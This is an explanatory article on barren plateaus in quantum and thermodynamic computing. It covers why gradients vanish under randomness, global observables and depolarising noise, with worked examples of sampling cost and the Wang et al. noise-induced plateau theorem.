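# Barren plateaus under noise and heat: why gradients vanish, and when training at low noise first helps

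## Gradients, noise and temperature: what the reader needs first

A barren plateau is a region of a training problem that is too flat for the usual training method, which follows the slope downhill. The slope shrinks exponentially as the system grows. The name comes from quantum computing, where researchers train circuits much as they would train neural networks. Ordinary deep networks have a related problem, and heat can cause something similar in classical devices that compute with fluctuating parts. Noise can both flatten the slope and hide whatever slope remains.

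### Following a slope

A trainable system has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the symbol θ. A loss L(θ) measures how far the system's output lies from the output its designers want. The loss as a function of all the parameters is the loss landscape, and the gradient is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

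new θ = old θ − (learning rate) × (slope at old θ)

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ with the loss L(θ) = (θ − 3)², and training starts at θ = 1. The loss there is 4 and the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves θ to 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. The second moves θ to 1.72, where the loss is about 1.64, and further updates bring θ closer to the minimum at 3.

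If we multiply the whole loss by one millionth, the minimum stays in the same place, but the slope at θ = 1 becomes −0.000004 and the same rule moves θ by only 0.0000004. If we knew the slope exactly, we could fix this completely by making the learning rate a million times larger. On a physical device we don't know the slope exactly, so a flat landscape does far more harm there than on paper.

Software for digital neural networks computes slopes with the chain rule, working back layer by layer. Physical devices often need a cruder method. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning*, describe the simplest one, which measures the loss with one parameter raised by a small amount ε and again with it lowered by ε, then divides the difference by 2ε. *Thermodynamic Networks* (2026) applies a version of this to a classical physical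 network that computes by settling into a steady state. The trainer nudges one parameter, waits for the network to settle again and records the change in the loss. The number of settlings grows with the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so a thousand of each means roughly a million settlings per update.

Training usually starts from random parameter values. One reason, in neural networks, is that if all the units in a layer start with identical weights, they compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, demonstrates this on a layer of 16 units. Constant starting weights gave every unit the same gradient, while random weights gave each unit a different one.

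The case for a random start was weaker for quantum circuits, but it looked reasonable. *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) describes a random circuit as a seemingly unbiased choice when little is known about a problem, or when the hardware cannot implement a circuit built around the problem's structure. The paper then shows what goes wrong. Random starts had also worked well for classical deep networks, despite earlier worries about their gradients.

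### Circuits with adjustable gates

A qubit is a two-state quantum system. Measuring it gives one of two results, here written +1 and −1, and the state before measurement determines only how likely each result is. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, or about a million for 20 qubits.

Gates are operations on one or a few qubits. In a parametrised quantum circuit, some gates rotate a qubit through an adjustable angle, and those angles are the parameters. McClean and colleagues simulated typical circuits, in which each layer rotates every qubit about a randomly chosen axis, then applies fixed gates that link neighbouring qubits. Each qubit has one angle per layer, so 10 qubits and 20 layers make 200 parameters. In practice, a quantum processor runs the circuit and an ordinary computer works out the next set of angles. People have proposed such circuits for simulating molecules,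 for optimisation and for machine learning.

The output is an average over measurements. The smallest example has one qubit, prepared so that measuring it always gives +1, and one gate that rotates it through an angle θ. After the rotation, the average measurement is cos θ. If we use this average as the loss, its minimum is at θ = π, where every measurement gives −1. At θ = π/2, the average is 0 and the slope is −1, which is steep enough for gradient descent.

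Each run of the device returns +1 or −1, each half the time, so the experimenter has to repeat the run and average the results to estimate the mean of 0. Each repetition is called a shot. A hundred shots leave a typical error of 0.1, and ten thousand leave 0.01, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many shots. Extra precision takes much less work on a digital computer because, as Skolik, McClean and colleagues (2020) point out in *Layerwise learning for quantum neural networks*, it can work out a gradient one digit at a time. According to McClean and colleagues, the work needed for an accuracy ε grows as 1/ε^α on a quantum device, where α is a small power (2 for plain averaging), but only as log(1/ε) on a digital computer.

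Ahmed's (2019) tutorial *Barren plateaus in quantum neural networks* computes slopes in a simulator, without sampling error, for a circuit with four qubits and a single layer of random rotations. The circuit's output is the probability that all four qubits read 0. Over 200 random versions of the circuit, the slope with respect to the last angle averaged −0.0009 with a variance of 0.0060, so a typical slope was about 0.08 in either direction. On a real device, a few thousand shots would determine a slope of that size to within about a tenth of its value, so it is not difficult to measure at four qubits.

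### Networks of fluctuating units

A classical device can also have random outputs. *p-Bits for Probabilistic Spin Logic* (2018) places the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, between an ordinary bit and a qubit. It is a classical object that can work at room temperature and flips rapidly between two states. *Self-correcting High-speed Opto-electronic Probabilistic Computer* (Aboushelbaya, Möslein and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for one unit. Its state m is either +1 or −1, and its input I is a weighted sum of its neighbours' states plus a constant of its own. At each update the device computes tanh(βI), which rises smoothly from −1 for very negative inputs to +1 for very positive ones, and then draws a random number between −1 and 1. The unit goes to +1 if tanh(βI) is larger than the random number, and otherwise to −1. With zero input the unit is equally likely to take either state, and with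 a very large input it hardly ever flips.

The symbol β is the inverse temperature, one divided by the temperature in energy units. A network that follows this rule for long enough reaches an equilibrium in which the probability of any configuration depends only on its energy E:

probability of a configuration = exp(−βE) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann distribution. The weights between units and the constant inputs determine E, and they are what training adjusts. At large β the network is cold and spends nearly all its time in the configurations of lowest energy. At small β it is hot, and all 2ᴺ configurations of N units become almost equally likely whatever the weights are.

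For a single unit in a field h, meaning a constant input that favours +1, the whole calculation fits on two lines. The energy is −h in the state +1 and +h in the state −1, so the two probabilities are in the ratio exp(βh) to exp(−βh). The average state is

(exp(βh) − exp(−βh)) / (exp(βh) + exp(−βh)) = tanh(βh).

With the field fixed at h = 1, the average is 0.96 at β = 2, 0.76 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, heat has removed most of the field's effect.

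In much of this hardware, β is a setting rather than a measure of the device's physical temperature. *CMOS + stochastic nanomagnets* (2023) calls it an algorithmic temperature and typically keeps it at 1. In *Probabilistic Computers for Neural Quantum States* (2025), Chowdhury, Pieterse and colleagues built their units on programmable chips and used digital random-number generators, while Aboushelbaya and colleagues obtained randomness from quantum fluctuations of light. By contrast, *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits* (2020) proposes a p-bit whose only source of randomness is the thermal noise of its own transistors. The same Boltzmann formula applies to all of them, and all of them require sampling. To train a network of 2,450 units, Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the averages from 10,000 samples at every step.

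Thermodynamic computers use units that vary continuously, such as voltages in small electrical circuits. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025) models a computer in which a programmable energy pushes each unit in some direction while heat moves it at random. The thermal energy kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, sets the strength of this random motion, and β is 1/kT. Whitelam trained the computer in a digital simulation to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already recognise handwritten digits. The parameters started at zero rather than at the usual random values, but the units did not remain identical because each had its own target to copy. Whitelam reads the answer at a fixed moment, before the device has reached equilibrium, so the Boltzmann distribution does not strictly describe the output.

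### Four things called noise

Device errors are faults in the operation itself. For example, a gate may rotate a qubit by slightly the wrong angle, or a qubit may lose its state to its surroundings. These errors change the device's average output, so taking more shots does not correct them. If a perfect circuit would have an average output of 0.8 and errors reduce it to 0.4, a million shots will give 0.400 to within about 0.001.

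Thermal fluctuations also change averages, as the tanh formula shows, but in a p-bit network or a thermodynamic computer they are part of the design. Conventional computers switch bits at energies far above the thermal fluctuations so that heat doesn't affect the calculation, whereas thermodynamic computing, as Quanta Magazine describes it, tries to use those fluctuations. Moderate thermal noise need not do much harm. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated a 74-unit device that classified handwritten digits with 97.25% accuracy with thermal noise and 97.70% without it, though over a thousand repetitions with noise, about 13% of the images were sometimes classified correctly and sometimes not. These results are for a device running at the temperature it was trained for, and they don't show what happens to training when the heat is much stronger.

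Sampling error is the random scatter in an estimate made from a limited number of shots. Taking more shots reduces it without changing the underlying average, and a small slope needs many shots to measure. How many depends on the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the true gradient divided by the random error in its estimate. If device errors or heat halve the slope while the scatter of single readings stays the same, the experimenter needs four times as many shots to restore the ratio. If the slope shrinks exponentially with the size of the system, the number of shots needed grows exponentially, and *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) notes that this would cancel any potential quantum advantage. McClean and colleagues warn that with far too few shots, gradient descent turns into a random walk. *How to find expressible and trainable parameterized quantum circuits?* (2026) bases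 its practical test of trainability on the same comparison and counts a circuit as effectively untrainable when its typical gradients fall below a set threshold. It adds that noise does not necessarily mean poor optimisation.

Most neural network training saves time by estimating each gradient from a small random batch of training examples, so successive updates differ even on a perfect digital computer. This minibatch noise does not act like a temperature. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) points out that it is much stronger in some directions than in others and shrinks where the gradients do, so training with it does not sample a Boltzmann distribution. Sampling error on a quantum device, by contrast, does not shrink on a plateau, since readings of +1 and −1 scatter just as widely where the landscape is flat.

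Barren plateaus under noise and heat involve device errors and thermal fluctuation, and how each combines with sampling error. Minibatch randomness matters mainly for ordinary deep networks.

### From vanishing gradients to barren plateaus

Researchers knew by the 1990s that gradients could vanish in classical networks. The training signal passes back through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. Dive into Deep Learning cites work by Bengio and colleagues from 1994 and gives an example with sigmoid units, an older type whose output curve is never steep. Even with sensibly scaled weights, the mean square of the gradient in these units falls at least sixteenfold at every layer. McClean and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients may have contributed to the early "winter" of deep networks, when interest in them declined. Better techniques, more data and more computing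 power later made such networks trainable.

McClean and colleagues introduced the term "barren plateau" in a 2018 paper. They showed that in a wide class of random circuits, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, whereas the vanishing gradient problem in classical neural networks had been tied to the number of layers. The exponential shrinking occurs even without hardware noise, as long as the circuit is random enough.

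Two years later, Wang, Fontana and colleagues (2020) proved in *Noise-induced barren plateaus in variational quantum algorithms* that noise is a separate cause of barren plateaus. They showed that, for a common class of device errors, the gradient vanishes exponentially with the number of qubits if the circuit's depth grows in proportion to that number, whatever the starting parameters. They also found that several existing remedies for the older kind of plateau, including pre-training and layer-by-layer training, did not appear to solve the new problem. Surveys have since adopted the distinction. For example, *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists hardware noise as a separate source of plateaus, alongside the circuit's expressivity, its entanglement and the locality of the quantity it measures.

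## What counts as a barren plateau

Any landscape has flat places, so a small slope in one circuit does not make a barren plateau. The term describes how the slopes shrink as the circuit gains qubits. Arrasmith, Cerezo and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization*, give a general definition. Suppose we choose all the parameters of an n-qubit circuit at random and look at the slope of the loss C with respect to one of them, θⱼ. The circuit has a barren plateau if, for every j,

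average slope = 0

variance of the slope ≤ F(n), where F(n) falls at least as fast as 1/bⁿ for some constant b > 1.

The average and variance are taken over random choices of the parameters, not over shots, so they would be the same on a device with no sampling error. An average of zero is harmless in itself, because it only means that upward and downward slopes cancel, which must happen when the parameters are angles that return to where they started. The variance matters more because its square root is the typical size of a slope. If b is 2, each extra qubit halves the variance, and twenty extra qubits divide it by about a million.

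Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a statement about a random starting point. For any threshold c,

probability that the slope is at least c in size ≤ variance / c².

If the variance is 10⁻¹², for example, the chance of starting on a slope of 0.001 or more is at most one in a million. Steep regions may still exist, but they fill a tiny share of the parameter space.

The definition above requires the slopes to vanish for every parameter, but *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term when only some of them vanish. Under the broader definition, a circuit can have a plateau in some directions and usable slopes in others.

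### An example with n qubits

Cerezo, Sone and colleagues (2020), in *Cost Function Dependent Barren Plateaus in Shallow Parametrized Quantum Circuits*, use an example that we can solve by hand. Each of n qubits starts in the state that always reads 0, and one gate rotates it through an angle θᵢ. It then reads 0 with probability cos²(θᵢ/2). The loss is the probability that the qubits do not all read 0:

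C = 1 − cos²(θ₁/2) × cos²(θ₂/2) × … × cos²(θₙ/2)

The minimum is C = 0, with every angle at zero. The slope of cos²(θ/2) is −½ sin θ, so the slope of the loss with respect to θⱼ is

½ sin θⱼ × (the product of cos²(θᵢ/2) over the other n − 1 qubits).

The sine averages to zero over a full turn, and so does the slope. The variance is therefore the average of the squared slope. Since the angles are independent, we can average each factor separately: sin² θ averages ½, and cos⁴(θ/2) averages 3/8. This gives

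variance = ¼ × ½ × (3/8)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/8)(3/8)ⁿ⁻¹.

At n = 4 the variance is 0.0066 and a typical slope is about 0.08, much as in Ahmed's simulation of a similar four-qubit circuit. At n = 50 the variance is 1.7 × 10⁻²² and a typical slope is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the slope at a random start is as large as one millionth is then less than two in ten billion.

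This circuit has no noise, a single layer and no gates linking the qubits. It is flat because the loss multiplies n numbers that are each usually well below one. Cerezo and colleagues also try a loss that averages the same numbers:

C = 1 − (cos²(θ₁/2) + … + cos²(θₙ/2)) / n

This loss is zero at the same angles, but the variance of its slope is 1/(8n²), so a typical slope at 50 qubits is 0.007. The slope still shrinks as the circuit grows, but only as a power of n. Cerezo and colleagues call such a loss trainable.

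### The gorge around the minimum

The first version of the loss still has a low region at 50 qubits, but random angles are very unlikely to land in it. The product of the n cosine factors averages (1/2)ⁿ over random angles. Because the product is never negative, the fraction of the parameter space where it reaches ½ is at most twice that average. The loss is therefore ½ or lower in at most 2/2ⁿ of the space, which is one eighth at n = 4 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at n = 50. Cerezo and colleagues named this small region a narrow gorge.

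"Narrow" refers to the gorge's volume. If we hold every angle but one at zero, the loss is sin²(θ/2), the same gentle curve for any number of qubits. If we turn all the angles together, the loss reaches ½ at about 47 degrees for four qubits and about 13 degrees for fifty. A random start misses the gorge because nearly all fifty angles would have to be close to zero at once.

Cerezo and colleagues warn that gradient descent would need an exponentially small learning rate to avoid stepping over the gorge. That seems too strong for this example. Close to the minimum, the loss is roughly a quarter of the sum of the squared angles for any n, so an ordinary learning rate works there. Larocca and colleagues also point out that in most cases the walls of a gorge can steepen only polynomially with n.

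Leaving the flat region doesn't guarantee a good solution either. Most practical losses are sums of several measured quantities, and each quantity has its own small regions where it differs from its average. Nemkov (2025), in *Statistical models of barren plateaus and anti-concentration of Pauli observables*, calculated how often two such regions overlap when the quantities are chosen at random. With n qubits, each region contains about 1/2ⁿ of the sampled points, but the overlap contains only about 1/4ⁿ. For ten qubits, that is about one point in a thousand versus one in a million. At most points off the plateau, therefore, only one term of the loss differs from its average and the rest are still flat. Nemkov expects many poor local minima there.

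### Why the loss concentrates

At 50 qubits, nearly every random setting in the product example gives a loss within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, which is an example of loss concentration. Arrasmith, Holmes and colleagues (2021) proved in *Equivalence of quantum barren plateaus to cost concentration and narrow gorges* that loss concentration and barren plateaus always occur together for a broad class of circuits whose number of parameters grows at most polynomially with n.

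Both directions of the proof are short. The difference in loss between two points is the sum of the slopes along a path between them, so if the slopes are exponentially small and the path isn't exponentially long, the difference must be exponentially small too. For the other direction, they used a property of common quantum gates called the parameter-shift rule. The slope at θⱼ is exactly half the difference between the loss with θⱼ turned forward by 90 degrees and the loss with θⱼ turned back by 90 degrees. If all losses are nearly equal, so are these two. When the landscape also has a minimum well below the average, a narrow gorge must surround it. (Noise can flatten the minimum as well, and then no gorge remains.)

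Larocca and colleagues attribute the concentration to the size of the space the circuit works in. The loss is an overlap between two vectors, one for the state and one for the measured quantity, in a space whose dimension grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in a million. Ordinary quantum algorithms succeed in the same space because their designers arrange the interference step by step, which doesn't happen in a randomly set circuit.

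One way to get a barren plateau is to use a highly expressive circuit, meaning one that can reach a large part of the space without favouring any of it. McClean and colleagues discovered this case. The circuit only has to match a completely random one in its averages and average squares, because a variance depends only on those. A circuit that does this is called a 2-design. In simulations with 2 to 24 qubits, McClean and colleagues measured just two of the qubits. The variance of the slope fell as they added layers, then levelled off at a value that dropped exponentially as the number of qubits rose.

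A global observable, a measured quantity that involves all the qubits at once, can flatten the cost landscape of even a shallow circuit, as in the product example. Cerezo and colleagues proved the same for circuits built from random blocks acting on neighbouring qubits. With a local observable, which involves only a few neighbouring qubits at a time, the slope in these circuits shrinks at worst polynomially, provided the number of layers grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

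Entanglement, the quantum correlation between qubits, can have the same effect on a local observable. Larocca and colleagues show this with a circuit that only rotates single qubits and then measures the first one. The variance of the loss is

(2/3) × (purity of the first qubit − ½),

where purity is 1 for a qubit in a definite state of its own and ½ for a qubit whose state is completely random. With a definite state the variance is 1/3. If the first qubit is half of a maximally entangled pair, its purity is ½ and the variance is zero, because its readings are random however we rotate it. In large, heavily entangled states, the purity comes exponentially close to ½.

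The choice of loss can also cause concentration. Rudolph, Lerch and colleagues (*Trainability barriers and opportunities in quantum generative modeling*, 2026) studied circuits that learn to produce strings of n bits with the same frequencies as a set of training data. A common loss for this task, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities of individual strings. There are 2ⁿ strings, so a practical number of shots gives almost no information about most of these probabilities, and they found the loss untrainable at any depth unless the circuit is already biased towards the data. Another loss, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole samples using a measure of similarity with an adjustable width. A fixed width makes the loss mostly global and flat, while a width proportional to n makes it mostly local and, for shallow circuits, trainable.

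A local loss, however, can miss correlations among larger groups of bits. Suppose the data consist of three bits, where the first two are coin flips and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Every pair of bits looks like two independent coin flips, so a loss that compares only pairs cannot distinguish these data from three independent coin flips. Rudolph and colleagues therefore recommend losses that mix local and global terms instead of the purely local losses that others had favoured.

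### Saddles, local minima and lazy networks

Training can also slow down at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the landscape curves up in some directions and down in others, so a small step to the side restores the slope. For example, L = x² − y² is flat at the origin, but at x = y = 0.1 its slopes are 0.2 and −0.2. On a barren plateau, the curvature vanishes along with the slope. In the product example, the second derivative with respect to θⱼ has a cosine in place of the sine, and its variance is the same as the slope's, (1/8)(3/8)ⁿ⁻¹. Skolik and colleagues call plateaus vast saddle points, but they mean regions where the first and higher derivatives all vanish.

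A local minimum traps gradient descent even when we know the slope exactly, because every small step leads uphill. In the product example, by contrast, moving each angle towards zero lowers the loss all the way to the minimum from almost any start, but the slope is too small to detect. The loss on a plateau is also close to its average over the whole landscape, whereas the loss at a local minimum may be much lower, and may even be good enough to use.

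Lazy training is easier to confuse with a plateau. In a very wide classical network, each weight hardly moves during training, yet the loss falls quickly. Liu, Lin and Jiang (2022), in *Laziness, Barren Plateau, and Noise in Machine Learning*, separate the two by what stays small: in laziness it is the change in each parameter, and in a barren plateau it is the change in the loss. They write ε for the difference between the output and its target. With a learning rate η, one small step changes this error by approximately

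−η × K × ε, where K is the sum of the squared slopes of the output over all the parameters.

Suppose a network has a million weights and the output has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each. Then K is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, one step moves each weight by only 0.0001 but reduces the error by a tenth.

A quantum circuit could in principle make up for tiny slopes in the same way. For random circuits whose readings are +1 and −1, Liu and colleagues derive a K of about 2L/2ⁿ, where L is the number of angles. Reaching K = 1 takes about 500 angles for a 10-qubit circuit, which is feasible, but more than 10¹⁴ for a 50-qubit circuit. Liu and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large circuits are lazy without having a plateau, at least if measurement is exact. This doesn't contradict the equivalence proof, which assumes that the number of parameters does not grow exponentially.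 Adding angles is also of little practical help for circuits with many qubits.

### What a small slope costs to measure

Liu and colleagues call the barren plateau a problem of precision, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose single readings scatter with a spread σ, and we want to detect a slope g. The average of N readings has a typical error of σ/√N. For this error to be no larger than the slope, we need about

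N = σ² / g²

readings. For readings of +1 and −1 that are about equally likely, σ is close to 1. A slope of 0.08, typical of the product example at four qubits, then takes about 150 shots. The typical slope at 50 qubits takes about 6 × 10²¹, which at a million shots per second would last almost 200 million years, and that is for one parameter and one update.

A larger learning rate compensates for a tiny slope if we know the slope exactly, but not if we estimate it from samples. Multiplying the loss by ten billion multiplies g and σ by the same factor, so σ²/g² doesn't change. Raising the learning rate instead only makes the random steps larger.

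The formula also distinguishes a plateau from an ordinary noisy gradient, which a moderate number of extra shots can resolve. On a plateau, the number of shots needed keeps rising as the circuit grows. In the product example, each extra qubit multiplies σ²/g² by 8/3 if σ stays near 1.

The value of σ depends on how we measure. *Pitfalls when tackling the exponential concentration of parameterized quantum models* (Aghaei Saem, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring the overlap between two states, the quantity measured in the product example. The swap test uses an extra qubit that reads +1 or −1 about equally often when the overlap is tiny, so σ is close to 1. Checking directly whether all the qubits read 0 gives a much smaller σ, but at 50 qubits the average chance of an all-zero reading is about 10⁻¹⁵. A million shots would almost certainly all give the same result,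 and the estimated slope would then be exactly zero.

### Changing the optimiser

Some optimization methods don't need the slope, which is hard to measure on a barren plateau. Arrasmith, Cerezo and colleagues tested three of them in simulation. Nelder–Mead compares the loss at the corners of a simplex, a triangle-like shape in parameter space, and moves or shrinks the shape according to which corners are best. Powell's method searches along one line after another, and COBYLA fits a flat surface to several loss values and steps down it.

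All three methods choose their next step by comparing losses, and loss concentration makes the differences between losses exponentially small, even for distant points. In the product example at 50 qubits, the losses at two random settings typically differ by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, little more than the typical slope. When sampling error is larger than the difference, the result of each comparison is essentially random. Nelder–Mead may then shrink its simplex too early and appear to have converged. In the simulations, the number of shots needed to make any progress in training grew exponentially with the number of qubits for all three methods.

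Aghaei Saem and colleagues extended the argument to any processing of the readings. On a plateau, the probability of each measurement result is exponentially close to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the parameters. If each measurement has a modest number of possible results, the readings from a polynomial number of shots are statistically indistinguishable from draws with those fixed probabilities. No later calculation can recover information that the readings don't contain. They used this to prove that gradient descent from a random start with that many shots is statistically indistinguishable from a random walk.

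They illustrated the result with 15 qubits, one rotation per qubit and a global observable. Training with 150 shots wandered at random, while training with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 shots converged towards a solution, as it did with exact values. The loss is a product of 15 cosines, and its slope has a variance of 1/2¹⁵, so the sampling formula σ²/g² also gives roughly 32,768 shots. The typical slope is 0.0055, much smaller than the error of about 0.08 that remains with 150 shots.

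Aghaei Saem and colleagues then tested four methods that had been put forward as possible remedies, on circuits of 9 to 17 qubits:

- Quantum natural gradient adjusts each step to how strongly the parameters change the quantum state.
- CVaR optimisation keeps only the best fraction of the readings and averages those.
- Neural-network initialisation trains a classical network that supplies the circuit's angles.
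- The rescaled gradient changes the scale of the parameter-shift estimate.

All four trained successfully with 2ⁿ shots, and none made meaningful progress with 10n shots, which is 170 at the largest size. The test used circuits chosen to have a plateau, so it does not show that these methods are useless elsewhere. Natural gradient, for instance, often converges faster on landscapes that have slopes. It can also be combined with a better starting point, but then it is the starting point that avoids the plateau.

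The proof does not cover measurements that use exponentially many different results. The paper acknowledges this gap but says that no current training method is known to use such measurements. Reading out n qubits does produce one of 2ⁿ strings, but standard methods reduce each string to a few numbers, such as whether two neighbouring qubits agree, and the proof applies to those.

### Flat slopes without a flat loss

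The usual test for a plateau is to sample the loss or its slopes at random settings and see how the variance changes with n. Sampling the loss takes less computation, because differences in loss between random points can be used to test the whole landscape at once, without checking each slope. The circuits that Arrasmith and colleagues simulated for the 2021 equivalence paper have three angles per qubit in each layer, so a circuit with 10 qubits and 60 layers has 1,800 slopes.

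That shortcut can miss parameters that have stopped mattering. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration*, start from the parameter-shift rule, by which a slope is half the difference between two losses. The difference can be small because every loss is close to the average, but it can also be small because the two losses rise and fall together. For a loss that averages zero, with the usual rotation gates, their formula becomes

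variance of the slope = ½ × (1 − r) × variance of the loss,

where r is the correlation between the two shifted losses. If the loss has a variance of 0.1 and r is 0.999, the variance of the slope is only 0.00005, although the loss itself varies plenty from one random setting to the next.

Li and colleagues describe two ways for r to approach 1. In the first, gates in the middle of the circuit carry a parameter's effect to qubits that are not measured at the end. In the second, the effect stays in the measured qubits, but the circuit spreads it so widely that it barely changes the value of the chosen observable. They simulated the first case in a tree-shaped circuit with 3 to 13 qubits, measuring only the last qubit and tracking one gate in the middle. As the circuit grew, the variance of that gate's slope fell with 1 − r, while the variance of the loss showed no comparable drop.

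This is compatible with the equivalence proof, which requires the slopes of all the parameters to vanish. Li and colleagues followed only one parameter, and others in the same circuit can keep the loss varying. Their result means that a varying loss doesn't show that every parameter is trainable. Computing the correlation r requires no extra measurements, because the parameter-shift rule already uses the same two shifted losses to compute the slope.

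## How noise flattens the loss of a quantum circuit

The plateaus described so far arise even in circuits without errors. Device errors also flatten the loss landscape, and in the simplest error model we can calculate exactly how much.

### Depolarising noise

Suppose that after each layer of an n-qubit circuit, the device keeps its state with probability 1 − p and otherwise replaces it with the completely random state, in which all strings of n bits are equally likely. This is global depolarising noise of strength p. In a circuit with L layers, the state survives to the end with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. If the device loses it even once, later gates can't bring it back, because every gate turns the completely random state into itself. The average output is therefore a mixture of the two cases:

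noisy loss = (1 − p)ᴸ × noiseless loss + (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ) × c

where c is the loss of the completely random state. The second term tends to c as L grows. It doesn't depend on the parameters, so it has no slope, and

noisy slope = (1 − p)ᴸ × noiseless slope.

This is exact, and it holds for every parameter at every setting.

With p = 0.01, a circuit of 100 layers keeps 0.37 of each slope, while a circuit of 1,000 layers keeps only 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If a slope would be 1 without noise and single readings have a spread of 1, the sampling formula σ²/g² gives about 7 readings for 100 layers and about 5 × 10⁸ for 1,000. At a million readings per second, 5 × 10⁸ readings take nine minutes, and that measures only one slope for one update. Doubling the depth to 2,000 layers squares the number of readings, which then take about 9,000 years. Halving the noise to p = 0.005 reduces the readings needed for the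 1,000-layer circuit to about 23,000.

As its slopes shrink, the loss approaches c. If it ranges from −1 to 1 without noise and c is 0, it ranges from −0.000043 to 0.000043 after 1,000 noisy layers. The minimum is still at the same angles, but the loss there is hardly lower than at the angles around it.

Real errors usually affect individual qubits rather than the whole register. Schmitt, Ekstrøm and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of the absence of noise-induced barren plateaus*, simulated depolarising noise on each of eight qubits and found the same kind of decay. With an error probability of 0.025, the average gradient fell from about 1 to 0.0001 within about 150 microseconds of circuit time. The same drop took roughly twice as long with an error probability of 0.005.

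### The theorem for errors on individual qubits

Wang and colleagues proved that this flattening occurs for a broad class of errors on individual qubits. The average results of the standard measurements X, Y and Z describe the state of one qubit. For n qubits we also need the averages of products, such as X on the first qubit times Z on the third. There are 4ⁿ − 1 averages in total, and all are zero in the completely random state.

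Local Pauli noise multiplies the X, Y and Z averages of a qubit by three fixed factors, each strictly between −1 and 1. (Depolarising noise on a single qubit is the case where the three factors are equal.) The theorem assumes that such noise acts on every qubit before the first layer and after each layer. If we write q² for the largest of the factors in size, then at every parameter setting

size of the slope ≤ √(8 ln 2) × N × a × h × √n × qᴸ⁺¹.

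Here N is the number of products in the measured quantity, and a is the largest coefficient among them. The number h measures how strongly the gate responds to its parameter, and is ½ for an ordinary rotation. In most applications, the factors in front of qᴸ⁺¹ grow at most as a power of n. If the depth L grows at least in proportion to n, qᴸ⁺¹ falls exponentially with n, and so does the bound. This is the noise-induced barren plateau. It appears for any q below 1, though weaker noise makes the decay slower.

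The proof cuts the circuit at the gate whose parameter we are varying, say in layer k. Before the cut, each round of noise brings the state closer to the completely random one. Wang and colleagues measure the remaining difference with a relative entropy, which is at most n to begin with and shrinks by a factor of at least q² per round. The size of the gate's effect on the state depends on the square root of this entropy, so after k rounds it is at most proportional to √n × qᵏ. After the cut, they follow the measured quantity backwards from the end of the circuit. Each of the L − k + 1 remaining rounds of noise shrinks the part of it that can vary by a factor of at least q. The slope is at most the product of the two results, and in

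qᵏ × qᴸ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ = qᴸ⁺¹

the layer number k cancels. An early gate acts on a fairly clean state, but the noise then erases most of its effect. A late gate has little noise after it, but it acts on a state that is already almost random.

*Beyond unital noise in variational quantum algorithms* (Singkanipa and Lidar, 2024) gives a simpler derivation, which collects all the averages into a single vector, the coherence vector. Perfect gates rotate this vector without changing its length. Unital noise, which leaves the completely random state unchanged, never lengthens it, and local Pauli noise shortens it in every round. For a fixed number of qubits, this shortening is enough to force the loss towards a constant as the circuit gets deeper, and the parameter-shift rule then implies that the slopes approach zero.

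The theorem's upper limit on the slope is very loose for circuits of moderate depth. With 50 qubits, ordinary rotation gates, a measured quantity with one product, and noise that multiplies every single-qubit average by 0.99, the limit at 100 layers is about 5. That is uninformative, because a slope in this circuit can't exceed 1. At 1,000 layers the limit is 0.05. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss itself, which shrinks as q²ᴸ⁺². Combined with the parameter-shift rule, it limits the slope at 1,000 layers to less than 0.0001, close to the result for global depolarising noise.

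The loss can flatten faster than these bounds suggest, because they assume the slowest possible decay, in which only one qubit's average matters at each step. The average of a ten-qubit product shrinks to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, of its size in every round, and gates that link qubits keep turning products of a few qubits into products of many.

Errors in the final measurement shrink the slope further. If each qubit's result flips with a probability of 2%, the bound is multiplied by 0.96 for every qubit in the smallest product that the experiment measures. The combined factor is 0.92 for a pair of neighbouring qubits but 0.13 for a global observable on 50 qubits. Otherwise, a local observable does not protect against this plateau, although it often protects against the noise-free kind. Wang and colleagues obtain the same scaling when they add Pauli errors that affect several qubits together,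 or miscalibrated rotations shared between qubits.

### Why larger problems need deeper circuits

A circuit of fixed depth escapes the theorem, but many proposed uses of these circuits don't allow a fixed depth.

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) is often applied to MaxCut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each node gets a qubit. A round of QAOA links the qubits whose nodes share an edge, then rotates every qubit, and each step has one adjustable angle. On a chip where the qubits form a line, qubits that must be linked are often far apart, so the device has to swap qubits along the line to bring them together. The depth of one round then grows at least in proportion to the number of qubits, n, so a noise-induced plateau can appear even if the number of rounds stays fixed. Some problems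 also seem to need more rounds as they grow.

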